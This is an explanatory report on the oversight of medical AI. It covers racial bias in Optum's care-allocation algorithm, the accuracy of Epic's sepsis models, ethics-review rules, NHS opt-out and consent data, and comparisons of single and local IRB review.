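Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose who gets them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, tested one of the most widely used of these algorithms.

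The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The algorithm did not use race. It used one year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient would cost the next year, on the assumption that the patients who need the most care cost the most. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had more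 trouble getting care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking the accuracy of its predictions would not have revealed the problem.

To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team did not measure how many patients became sicker because they missed out on the programme. Doctors could have corrected some of the bias, but only 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black.

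The team also trained new models on the same hospital's records. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted cost, and 26.7% when a model predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

Optum, the algorithm's manufacturer, confirmed the bias using its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted cost with predicted illness, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. (Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84%.) Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that New York regulators called on Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study. It is unclear how many health systems switched to the corrected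 version.

Ethics review would probably not have caught the fault, because the Common Rule generally doesn't cover a company developing an algorithm as a product or hospitals using it in their operations.

Even a committee that saw the plan might have approved it, because the algorithm did not use race and its target, cost, was standard in the industry. The Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted cost. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that ethics and compliance teams may also have lacked the training to test for unfairness. But a member with no statistical training could still have asked whether people who struggle to see a doctor would have low costs and therefore appear healthy.

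### A sepsis model that missed most cases

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 the medical software company Epic released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

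An alert helps most when doctors haven't already noticed the problem. In just 183 cases, 7% of the total, the model identified sepsis in a patient who did not get antibiotics promptly.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the way Epic trained the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, although hospitals bill in different ways. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics or tests. The model therefore learned partly to predict what doctors already suspected. In a follow-up test, the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients received treatment or tests (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

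The 2021 test did not show how many patients the model harmed, because doctors could still recognise and treat sepsis that the model missed. The more likely harms are wasted time, ignored alerts and false reassurance from a low score, none of which the test measured directly.

An ethics committee would not normally have reviewed the model's use either, because a hospital installing Epic's software is providing care, not doing research. Committees did review research that tested the software. For a larger evaluation published in 2026, researchers needed approval at every site, although the model was already producing alerts about patients. A committee would have struggled to find the original fault in a written application, but it could have asked for a local test before the hospital relied on the alerts.

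### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared it with the original on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. For the second row of the table, they set each alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

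| Result across the four health systems | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new model was better at every site, but staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The results also leave out some of the patients who became ill fastest, because the model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

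A model's measured accuracy also depends on how its scores are evaluated. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the revised model in 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. A nurse looking at a score doesn't know whether it will be the patient's highest, so the lower figure may be closer to what the nurse experiences.

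Hospitals have been slow to replace the original model. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new model and more than 100 were still using the old one. Michigan relied on the old model's alerts until it switched in about November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their criticism. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether the new model saves lives.

### The rule against weighing long-range effects

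Even when an American ethics committee reviews a study, under the Common Rule it should not count the long-range effects of applying the findings among the study's risks. If a team only trains a model on old records, the model's mistakes are most likely to harm future patients, and the rule can exclude that harm from the risks the committee considers.

The rule makes it harder for committee members to block research because they dislike how the results might be used. A study showing that an expensive drug doesn't work could lead insurers to stop paying for it, but patients are still better off if doctors know. Distant effects are also hard to predict. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, which criticises the rule, accepts that worries about overreach are reasonable, since almost any action could cause some harm.

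But the rule is lopsided, because it lets a committee count the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour but not weigh the harm from applying that knowledge against it. The argument about unpredictability is also weaker for a medical AI model than for basic science. If a team says it is building a tool to choose who gets extra nursing, a committee can easily foresee that the tool might choose the wrong people.

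Committees can ask some of these questions under the existing rules. They have to consider whether a study's design is sound, which lets them question whether cost is a good measure of need. If the study uses the model to allocate care, the chance that a patient wrongly misses out is an immediate risk of the research. According to HHS's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, IRBs commonly consider how research affects people outside the study and their communities, although the regulations contain little about such people.

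### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University avoided the rule by attaching a separate review to research funding. Since 2020, applicants for certain AI grants have had to submit a statement, which can be as short as a page, describing their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to other countries, and explaining how they will reduce those risks.

The funder first chooses proposals for their scientific merit. At least two panel members, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective, then read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. Low-risk projects pass with written comments, while the teams behind other projects must respond to the panel's concerns before they get the money. The panel can recommend rejection, but the funder makes the final decision.

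*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals. The panel asked 16 teams for a response, including all six with large grants, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panel members raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

One team wanted to detect stress in people at work. The panel asked how the team would guard against employers using the technology for surveillance, and the team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper. This was a modest concession, because an employer could copy the technology without the protections.

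Every researcher who answered a survey was willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design, though the sample was small (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a specific change. Another said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected, which would be a common problem for projects using old medical records.

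These results may be too favourable. The leaders of 12 of the 35 smaller projects did not answer the survey, and a few researchers had applied for the grants partly because they liked the idea of the review. The evaluation also did not track whether the projects caused less harm.

The panel's review takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University. Researchers also need time to write the statement, and the funder has to schedule time for the review. Stanford HAI (2024) reported that by November 2024 the scheme had covered more than 160 proposals and 250 researchers, and that bias had come up in 80% of the projects. David Magnus, a founder of the scheme, says in Stanford University's *Q&A* that the biggest challenge is expanding to 400 or 4,000 proposals. Bernstein and colleagues think staff could screen out about half before academics read them.

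The scheme would have had a better chance than an IRB of catching the fault in the cost algorithm. Its instructions use a healthcare algorithm biased against Black people as an example, and suggest testing such algorithms on each under-represented group. But the founders acknowledge that their panel could approve a triage algorithm that later turns out to be racially biased. The scheme also wouldn't have applied to Optum and Epic, because they didn't need a Stanford grant. A hospital could apply the same idea by refusing to pay for a model until the seller provides results for different groups of patients.

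### How access to records protects patients

Studies that look for bias in medical algorithms also need patient records. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the cost algorithm's bias because they had its inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get together. If a data holder takes an extra year to approve such a study, patients may spend that year subject to a faulty algorithm, so slow approval can reduce protection as well as delay new treatments.

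The Michigan test appeared about three years after the first version of Epic's model went on sale, and the test at four health systems appeared about four years after the revised version did. Slow data access may not explain either gap, because researchers also had to wait for hospitals to install the model and for enough patients to develop sepsis, and then analyze the results.

Access to many hospitals' records is especially important for checking a model on small groups. In the 2026 test, only 32 of Michigan's sepsis cases were in Asian patients. If the model caught 60% of such cases, the 95% margin of error would be about 17 percentage points, so the true rate could be from 43% to 77%. The four health systems together had 198 such cases, which would cut the margin to about seven points. Each system analysed its own patients, so they didn't have to exchange records. The researchers found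 no major differences in accuracy by race beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group.

A model may also perform badly for a group because its training data included too few patients from that group. This can happen if the hospital that treats most of them takes too long to approve access, or if patients who refuse consent differ from those who agree. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of bias in health data based on a *learning curve*, which shows how a model improves as it gets more data. If accuracy for a group is still rising, more records will probably help. If accuracy has levelled off but is still low, the problem may have another cause. More records would not have fixed the cost algorithm, because it would only have predicted Black patients' lower spending more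 precisely.

Some delay before a hospital starts using a model can be worthwhile if researchers use the time to test it. They can run the model silently for a few months, comparing its scores with what happens to patients while doctors and nurses see no alerts. If the model is good, some patients will miss out on its help during the test. With Epic's original model, that loss would have been small because the model rarely caught cases of sepsis that doctors were slow to treat. A silent test is also easier before staff start to rely on a model. Ideally, Wong, Currey and colleagues would have run both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

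## What patients say, and what they do when they can opt out

Even with fast access, researchers can test a model only on patients who leave their records in the data. One argument for ethics review is that it gives patients the confidence to do so. What people tell pollsters about research on their records differs a great deal from England's published counts of those who opt out.

### Who people would share their records with

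In May 2026, 35% of UK adults supported using patient data to develop AI and digital tools, compared with 45% for research and 43% for planning services. The figures come from Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, a survey of 1,279 people aged 16 and over. About half supported NHS partnerships with universities and other research organisations, 42% with drug companies and 35% with technology companies.

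The same people sounded much keener when asked about their own records. Eighty-nine percent were comfortable with someone using those records, though this apparently includes the 49% who said it depended on the situation.

Germans' willingness to share health data also depends on who receives it. In a 2025 survey, *Health data sharing in Germany*, 43% were willing to share their data with public research institutions for medical research and 29% with private ones, while 66% were unwilling to share it with technology companies. Willingness was highest for health insurers, at 57%, perhaps because most Germans belong to non-profit public insurance funds. *Enabling secure and self determined health data sharing and consent management* cites a much higher figure, 79%, for Germans willing to share "anonymized" data for research. The promise of anonymity may explain part of the gap.

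*Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics* reports that 72.8% of people in South Korea would give their medical records to third parties for health AI, and 64.1% would give genetic data. The researchers first asked whether people wanted to use such technology themselves, and 79.6% did. Asking this first may have made people more likely to say they would share their data.

Longer discussions give people time to explain when they would accept data sharing. *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* describes eight British focus groups, in which participants generally trusted universities and suspected companies of putting profit first. But they would accept a company's involvement if it clearly benefited patients. They also had reasonable doubts that anonymisation would protect people with rare conditions.

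NHS England's *Cohort 3* (2025) reports on a larger exercise, in which 106 people completed 18 hours of discussion and heard from doctors, researchers and privacy groups. They wanted the NHS to keep an opt-out that covers research, instead of asking everyone for consent first. About a quarter saw a strong argument for allowing no opt-out, since patients get free care in return. De-identification and secure data environments reassured most participants.

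The organisers separately consulted 72 people from groups that such exercises often miss, and many of them found these safeguards less convincing. Transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse were particularly worried that someone could use even secure, de-identified data against them.

### Why answers about a hypothetical study are weak evidence

Agreeing with a pollster doesn't commit people to anything, and they may not know the rules or what they have already chosen. In the May 2026 survey, 27% thought they had opted out of sharing their data. England's actual opt-out rate was 5.62%. The survey covered the whole UK, but that can't explain such a large difference. Women also reported fewer opt-outs than men, although in official figures more women than men have opted out.

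Stated intentions are no more reliable. medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026) reports that nearly half of people say they would opt out after hearing a neutral description of the current NHS rules. Some presumably would if they knew how, since 36% of people in the May survey didn't know they could, but others would never get round to it.

An Australian experiment shows how much participation can depend on the default. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers asked mothers for permission to link their children's vaccination and hospital records. They randomly assigned 564 mothers to an opt-in group, where they would include a child only if the mother agreed, and 565 to an opt-out group, where they would include the child unless she refused. They could include 21% of children in the opt-in group and 95.6% in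 the opt-out group. Because the assignment was random, the mothers' opinions were presumably similar in both groups. About three-quarters of them went along with whichever default they got, so neither percentage measures how many wanted to take part.

### care.data and the 2021 plan

Opt-out counts are better evidence than patients' stated views of how people react to a real event, because they record what people did. Two failed attempts to collect GP records show how large that reaction can be.

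NHS England began widely promoting care.data, a national database of patient records, in 2014 and abandoned it in 2016 after losing public trust. Official counts published in 2016 showed that 1.23 million people had registered the objection that later became the national data opt-out. They also showed about 1.46 million "type 1" opt-outs, which stop a GP practice from sending a patient's record elsewhere for purposes beyond their care. Most people with one type of opt-out had both, so adding the totals would count them twice.

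Some of these people may not have chosen to opt out. An analysis of 2017 data suggested that a few GP practices had opted patients out by default. medConfidential disputes this, pointing out that the total kept rising after the NHS wrote to everyone with the national opt-out in 2018, when patients who had never asked for one might have cancelled it. But many people ignore official letters, so the lack of cancellations doesn't prove that these patients chose to opt out.

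In May 2021 the government announced a plan to collect coded GP records for research and planning, and gave people until 23 June to object. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) found in *NHS national data opt-outs* that the number of opt-outs rose by 1,339,862 between the end of May and the end of June. It had risen by about 80,000 in the previous 35 months, so the plan and the campaign against it almost certainly caused nearly all the increase.

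| Date | National opt-outs | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 1.23 million | 2.2% |
| End of May 2021 | 1.68 million | 2.77% |
| End of June 2021 | 3.02 million | 4.97% |
| March 2025 | 3.46 million | 5.6% |
| End of May 2026 | About 3.5 million | 5.62% |

The last total is estimated from the opt-out rate. About 1.7 million of the three million opt-outs that Goldacre blamed on "missteps" therefore date from before June 2021. The effect of the 2021 plan has lasted, though. The government postponed it that summer, but the opt-out rate was still 5.40% in January 2024.

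Some of these patients may have chosen the wrong opt-out. medConfidential says that the type 1 opt-out was the one that would have kept GP records out of the new database, but that NHS England clearly advertised only the national opt-out. The type 1 rate rose by about a quarter, from 2.59% to 3.3%, while the national rate roughly doubled.

### The Palantir opt-outs of 2026

In 2023 NHS England gave Palantir, an American software company, the main role in a £330 million contract for the Federated Data Platform. The platform connects data held by different NHS organisations for planning and day-to-day operations (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). Campaigners object to Palantir's work for the Israeli military and for American immigration enforcement.

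On 21 August 2026 James Frith, the minister for health innovation, told MPs that national opt-outs had risen by about 60,000 in four months. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Frith attributed the rise to media interest and was concerned that mistrust of Palantir would make people less willing to share data. An earlier rise of about 20,000 followed the platform's announcement in 2023. The letter also put the opt-out rate before the 2021 plan below 1%, but Tazare and colleagues' figure of 2.77% comes directly from official counts.

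The 60,000 people are about 0.1% of England's population, and the rise in June 2021 was 22 times as large. The cause of this rise is also harder to identify. Both the sale listings for UK Biobank data and a bill to create a single patient record made the news during the four months. Some people would have opted out anyway, since the rate had been rising slowly before 2026.

The May survey gives some support to Frith's explanation. A third of respondents remembered stories about Palantir. Of these, 41% said the stories made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said they did not. Among people who remembered stories about UK Biobank, 29% said yes and 32% said no. But these figures may include people who had already opted out, and people who say they are more likely to opt out may not do so. Palantir probably accounts for some of the 60,000, and perhaps most, but nobody has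 measured its share.

Opting out has not achieved what most of these patients wanted, because the national opt-out doesn't currently apply to products on the platform, according to a ministerial answer published by UK Parliament. If a patient opts out because of Palantir, their records stay on Palantir's platform but are left out of many research datasets. openDemocracy reports that NHS England originally said patients would be able to opt out of the platform, then removed the promise from its website.

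Research is losing patients because of a dispute over the Palantir NHS data platform. Other patients have objected to the platform directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Palantir NHS data platform*, reports that more than 44,000 people have used their legal right to object to the platform handling their data, and that a health charity counts more than 85,000 complaints to hospitals. Fewer patients might withdraw from research if they had a simple way to refuse only the platform.

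### How consent changes who is in the data

Losing records at random does little harm to a large study. In an example from Tazare and colleagues, a study of 10 million adults has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer. That chance would fall to 78% if 5% opted out at random, and to 71% if 20% did. The more serious problem is that people who share their records may differ from people who don't.

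Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009), in *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*, reviewed 17 studies that asked patients for consent. Of 161,604 eligible patients, 66.9% agreed, and rates in individual studies ranged from 37% to 93%. Patients who agreed often differed from the others in age, sex, race, income, education or health, but the direction of the difference varied between studies. For example, women were more likely to agree in some studies and less likely in others. All six studies that looked at health found a difference, but the consenting patients were sicker in some and healthier in others.

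Requiring consent can exclude the patients researchers most need to study, as happened in a Canadian stroke registry. *Variation in recruitment across sites in a consent-based clinical data registry* describes how nurses had to ask each patient for permission, but some patients couldn't communicate and others left hospital before a nurse reached them. Patients who consented had a significantly lower death rate than those who did not, so a registry limited to them would have made strokes look less deadly. Kho and colleagues report that the researchers stopped their follow-up surveys and record linkage because of this bias. The registry later switched to de-identified data with a consent waiver.

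Many of the missing stroke patients had never refused. Better staffing or translation could have helped enroll some of them, but not patients who died within hours, before they could sign a consent form.

In *The impact of consent on observational research*, Macleod and Watt (2008) repeated their comparison of the care of affluent and deprived women with breast cancer in Britain. The original analysis used records that they could read without consent, while the second included only women who had agreed to fill in a questionnaire. The second dataset contained no women whose cancer was locally advanced or had already spread when they sought care, so a model trained on it could have learned nothing about them.

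Zheng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias*, measured how requiring written consent would affect an estimated disease rate. An IRB had let them read the records of 2,202 American veterans having a first prostate biopsy. Staff had also asked these men to join a separate study, and 1,238 gave written consent. The biopsy found cancer in 58% of the men who consented and 69% of those who did not. The rate among all 2,202 men was 63%, so a study of only those who consented would have underestimated it by five percentage points. The separate study also took blood and asked for questionnaires, so a consent form that covered only records might have produced a smaller difference.

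In Geneva the bias was in the opposite direction. Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *REPRESENT*, studied 44,819 hospital patients who were mailed a consent form. Only 23% signed it, although just 6% actively refused. Cancer was more common among those who signed (7.6%) than among those who didn't reply (4.2%), while dementia and drug abuse were less common. Applying a correction from the prostate study to the Geneva data would therefore make the error worse.

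### A small opt-out with a large effect

Even an opt-out that few patients use can distort a result if people with a particular disease are more likely to leave. Suppose that 10,000 people in a population of one million have a stigmatised illness, so the true rate is 1%. The measured rate is:

*people with the illness who stay ÷ everyone who stays*

In a population of one million, an illness that affects 1% of people affects 10,000. If 20% of them opt out and 5% of everyone else does, the records would cover 8,000 people with the illness and 940,500 without it. The measured rate would be 8,000 ÷ 948,500, or 0.84%. Researchers would underestimate the rate by about a sixth, even though only about 5% of the population had opted out.

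| Opt-outs among people with the illness | Opt-outs among others | Opt-outs overall | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.0% | 1.00% |
| 20% | 20% | 20.0% | 1.00% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.1% | 0.95% |
| 20% | 5% | 5.2% | 0.84% |

The second row loses four times as many people as the last row but gives the right answer. A low national opt-out rate is therefore only partly reassuring.

Nobody knows which row of the table best matches England. By the end of June 2021, 6.0% of people in their forties had opted out, compared with 1.4% of children under ten, and local rates ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham. Rates showed no clear pattern by deprivation. Researchers can adjust for age and place, but Tazare and colleagues had no data on the illnesses of people who had opted out. NHS England could publish the opt-out rate for each common diagnosis, as it already does for age and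 sex, if it can do so without identifying anyone.

medConfidential argues that the damage is imaginary. It says the national cancer registry predicted disaster from opt-outs and survived, and that researchers would have complained loudly if opt-outs had spoiled the pandemic data. This is fair evidence against a catastrophe, but a missing sixth of a stigmatised illness might not be obvious to anyone.

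GP practices that don't contribute to research databases leave a larger gap in British GP data than patients who opt out. Only 32% of practices contribute to the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a major research database, according to a ministerial answer in *Medical Records* (Ahmed, 2026). Practices choose whether to contribute, and persuading more of them to join would add far more patients than reversing every opt-out.

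### Four ways to give patients a choice

*Opt-in consent* means that a researcher may use a patient's records only if the patient agrees to that study. With *broad consent*, a patient agrees once to future research of a general kind. *Dynamic consent* usually gives patients an online account where they can change their choices, for example by allowing university studies but refusing companies. An *opt-out* system includes the records of everyone who hasn't objected.

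| Model | Burden | Coverage | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in for each study | A new request for every study | 19% to 93% of patients in ten studies | Patients decide on each project |
| Broad consent | One request | 66% to 99% in four studies, but 23% in Geneva | One decision about studies nobody has planned yet |
| Dynamic consent | An online system and repeated messages | Depends on the default for people who never log in | Patients can choose by project or user |
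| Opt-out | Public notices, and effort only from those who object | About 96% in two studies and 94% in England | Patients can refuse, if they know how |

Most of the coverage figures come from de Man and colleagues' review. They depend on how people were asked as well as on the type of consent. Postal requests without reminders got 53% agreement on average, while asking in person or by phone got 86%. Opt-in studies also tended to lose people with less education and lower incomes. In the Australian experiment, mothers who opted in had more education and higher incomes than those who did not, but there was no such difference in the opt-out group.

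People disagree about how much control they want. In a study of heart patients, *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, some thought agreeing to treatment already covered the use of AI, some favoured one broad consent, and others wanted to decide every time. The patients worried more about outside companies than about their own doctors. In a German poll, 88% preferred opt-in to opt-out, whereas the English participants chose an opt-out after 18 hours of discussion. The discussion may have changed their minds, or the two countries may differ.

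An opt-out with a few choices looks like the best compromise for research on existing records. Someone who distrusts technology companies could refuse them access and still allow university research. The English participants recommended a similar system, with occasional reminders of each person's current choice. The reminders matter because an opt-out gives little control to the many people who wrongly believe they have already used it. The reminders would probably also raise the opt-out rate, but that is acceptable because silence is better evidence of consent when people know their current choice.

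### Whether ethics review keeps patients in

Opt-outs can support a case for keeping ethics review strict. Patients can't inspect research projects themselves, so they have to trust that someone else has. If a scandal leads patients to opt out, careful researchers lose those patients' data as well as careless ones, because the national opt-out doesn't distinguish between them. A committee that prevents a scandal therefore protects other teams' access to data too.

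The same evidence can instead support the conclusion that patients react to secrecy and commercial use and pay little attention to ethics committees. In 2020 the NHS collected GP records for pandemic research, and according to medConfidential almost nobody opted out in response. A year later it planned to collect similar records for much broader purposes, and more than a million people opted out within weeks. The pandemic made people unusually willing to help, but by 2021 the purpose of the collection and officials' explanation of it had also changed. The Palantir dispute concerns a contract for running hospitals, which research ethics committees don't review.

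The second explanation fits the opt-out figures better, and it also fits the surveys, in which support varies by 10 percentage points or more depending on who will use the data. But most patients have probably never heard of research ethics committees, so they wouldn't react to a lighter review until something went wrong. The current figures can't show how they would behave then.

A data holder could test part of this when it next writes to patients about a project. It would tell half of them, chosen at random, that an ethics committee had approved the project, and send the rest the same letter without that sentence. If 5% of patients opted out after the shorter letter, about 6,700 patients in each group would give a good chance of detecting a fall to 4% among those told about the approval. Unlike a survey, the test would record whether patients opted out of a real study of their own records.

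## Comparisons of one central review with many local reviews

Patients who want research on their records checked probably don't mind whether one committee does it or ten. The number matters much more to researchers, because a team that trains an AI model on records from ten American hospitals may have to deal with ten IRBs, each with its own forms. If nine of those IRBs would only repeat the first one's work, single review, in which one committee decides for all ten hospitals, should save time without weakening protection.

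### One study, many verdicts

Elaine Larson, a nursing researcher at Columbia University, saw how much ethics committees differ when 68 hospitals joined the same study of working conditions in intensive care. The study combined a nurse survey with staffing figures and Medicare data on past patients. Relias Media's *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports that 14 hospitals classed the study as exempt, 12 sent it to the full committee, and most of the others gave it expedited review. Approval took from one to 303 days, and application forms ran from one to 31 pages.

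The exemption criteria come from federal rules that are the same everywhere, even though hospitals can have good reasons to treat a study differently, such as serving different kinds of patients. Larson's team thought the study clearly qualified for expedited review, so in its view 14 hospitals were too lenient and 12 were stricter than necessary.

Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) had a similar experience with an observational study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One committee exempted the study, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review and one rejected it as too risky. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals, or 109 hours per clinic. Twelve committees asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of them insisted. All the clinics belonged to one federal health system, so it is harder to attribute the disagreement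 to local circumstances.

Committees don't always disagree this much. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* describes a study at 14 sites whose committees mostly chose similar levels of review and took an average of 14 days. The local research teams took 45 days to submit their applications.

Organisations can be slow to respond even when they accept another committee's approval. Ireland's IDS-TILDA study follows people with intellectual disabilities as they age, and recruits them through disability services. In 2019, after Trinity College Dublin's ethics committee had approved a fourth round of data collection, the study team asked 48 organisations to approve it too. McCausland, Haigh and colleagues (2024) report in *IRB challenges in multisite studies* that 43 of them accepted the Trinity approval, together with a letter explaining what had changed since the previous round.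 Those 43 organisations took from less than a week to 44 weeks to respond.

One of the other five organisations wanted a full application and its own versions of the patient leaflets, which took 47 weeks and 70 emails and phone calls. No organisation asked to change the study plan. These organisations already knew the study well, so a new team might wait longer. The approvals for the first round had taken 18 months.

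A few slow organisations do little harm to a study that can start without them, but they can hold up an AI project that needs records from every hospital. In the Irish study, 42 of the 48 organisations gave approval within 13 weeks. If ten hospitals each had the same chance of doing so, and their delays were unrelated, the chance that all ten would finish within 13 weeks would be only 26%.

### How single review works

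American hospitals can't simply ignore their own committees, because they remain responsible for research on their premises. Single review therefore takes several steps:

1. The lead research team finds an IRB willing to review the study for everyone.
2. Each of the other hospitals signs a *reliance agreement*, which says that it will accept that IRB's decision and sets out who does what.
3. The reviewing IRB approves the study plan and the lead team's own site.
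4. Each of the other hospitals sends the IRB its *local context*, such as relevant state laws and its usual treatments, and carries out its own checks on staff, safety and conflicts of interest.
5. The reviewing IRB approves each hospital's part in the study, and the hospital lets the work begin.

Negotiating a new reliance agreement for every study would use up much of the time that central review saves. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, therefore paid for a standard agreement, which Cobb, Witte and colleagues (2019) describe in *The SMART IRB platform*. More than 1,300 institutions have joined it. They still have to settle some points for each study, including who decides whether researchers may use identifiable records without patients' authorization.

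NIH has required review by a single IRB for most of the multi-site studies it funds since January 2018, and the Common Rule has required it for most federally funded multi-site studies since January 2020. A committee advising HHS had recommended that NIH encourage single review and gather evidence before requiring it. The requirement doesn't cover exempt research, so it doesn't affect an AI team whose use of de-identified records never needed IRB review.

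### What the comparisons found

Early evidence came from the National Cancer Institute, which ran a central IRB for large cancer trials. An institute official called an evaluation "objective confirmation" that central review improves the process (Medical Xpress, 2009). The evaluation covered staff effort, time and cost, but left out early-stage and children's trials.

*Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model* reports an average approval time of 81 days at 13 sites that accepted one IRB's decision in a trial of two flu vaccines in people with heart disease. The time saved depends on the comparison. This often-cited figure is 40 days shorter than the 121 days at the only site in the evaluation that kept its own review, and 22 days shorter than the published average of 103 days for academic medical centres.

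Neither comparison is strong, because one site could be slow for many reasons and the published average comes from other studies. The evaluation had no control group, and the sites reported their own times. Single review also cost more than the estimates for local review, and only 47% of those involved said they were satisfied with it.

*A comparison of institutional review board models and study efficiency* (Kohlmann, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found almost no difference in approval time between single and local review. It covered 110 sites in ECHO, an American research programme on how the environment affects children's health. Each site chose which kind of review to use. The median time from submission to approval was 19 days with single review and 20 days with local review (p = 0.71). A one-day gap would often appear by chance even if both kinds of review were equally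 fast.

Sites with single review enrolled their first participant after a median of 191 days, compared with 243 at the other sites. Times varied so widely that this 52-day difference could be due to chance (p = 0.50). The sites also weren't assigned at random. If hospitals with slow committees were more likely to choose single review, a real benefit might not show up in the comparison.

Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020), in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, followed an observational study of brain injuries in 18 countries. Centres in countries with central review waited longer, a median of 138 days compared with 50 in countries with local review. But this compares Spain and Serbia with Germany and Britain, whose committees differ in many other ways.

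| Study | Central review | Local review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccine trial, US | 81 days on average | 121 days | Only one site with local review |
| ECHO, US | Median 19 days | Median 20 days | Sites chose their own kind of review |
| Brain injury study, Europe | Median 138 days | Median 50 days | Compares different countries |

Central review is a poor reform if other hospitals' committees then review the whole study again. In the European study, centres waited a median of 189 days in countries where this happened, compared with 98 days where central approval was enough by itself.

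The ECHO result is the most relevant to research on records because ECHO is observational and carries little physical risk. It also suggests that single review may save little time where local review is already fast, since ECHO's local committees needed only 20 days. The benefit could be larger at hospitals like Mount Sinai, where even expedited reviews took a median of 47 days.

### Why the delay moves elsewhere

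Many research offices now manage single review through IREx, a website that records how long each step takes. Serdoz, Edwards and colleagues (2022) published its figures in *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*. *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review* (Johnson, Singleton and colleagues, 2022) gives similar figures for the Trial Innovation Network, a federally funded group with three reviewing IRBs. The two sets of figures overlap because the network uses IREx.

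| Step | IREx | Trial Innovation Network |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the study plan and lead site | 33 days | 56 to 78 days |
| Getting another site ready to apply | 108 days (2020) | 95 days (2021) |
| Approving that site | 12 days | 12 to 14 days |

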